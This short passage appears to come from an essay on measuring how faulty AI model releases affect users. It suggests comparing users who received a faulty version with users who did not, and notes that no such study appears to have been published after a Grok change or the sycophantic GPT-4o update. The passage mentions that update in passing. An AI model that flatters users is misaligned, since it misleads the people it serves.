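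An experiment that gave people false facts for months would be unethical. After accidentally releasing a faulty version of an assistant, a company could instead survey users who received it and compare them with similar users who didn't. Neither xAI nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison after the Grok change or the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
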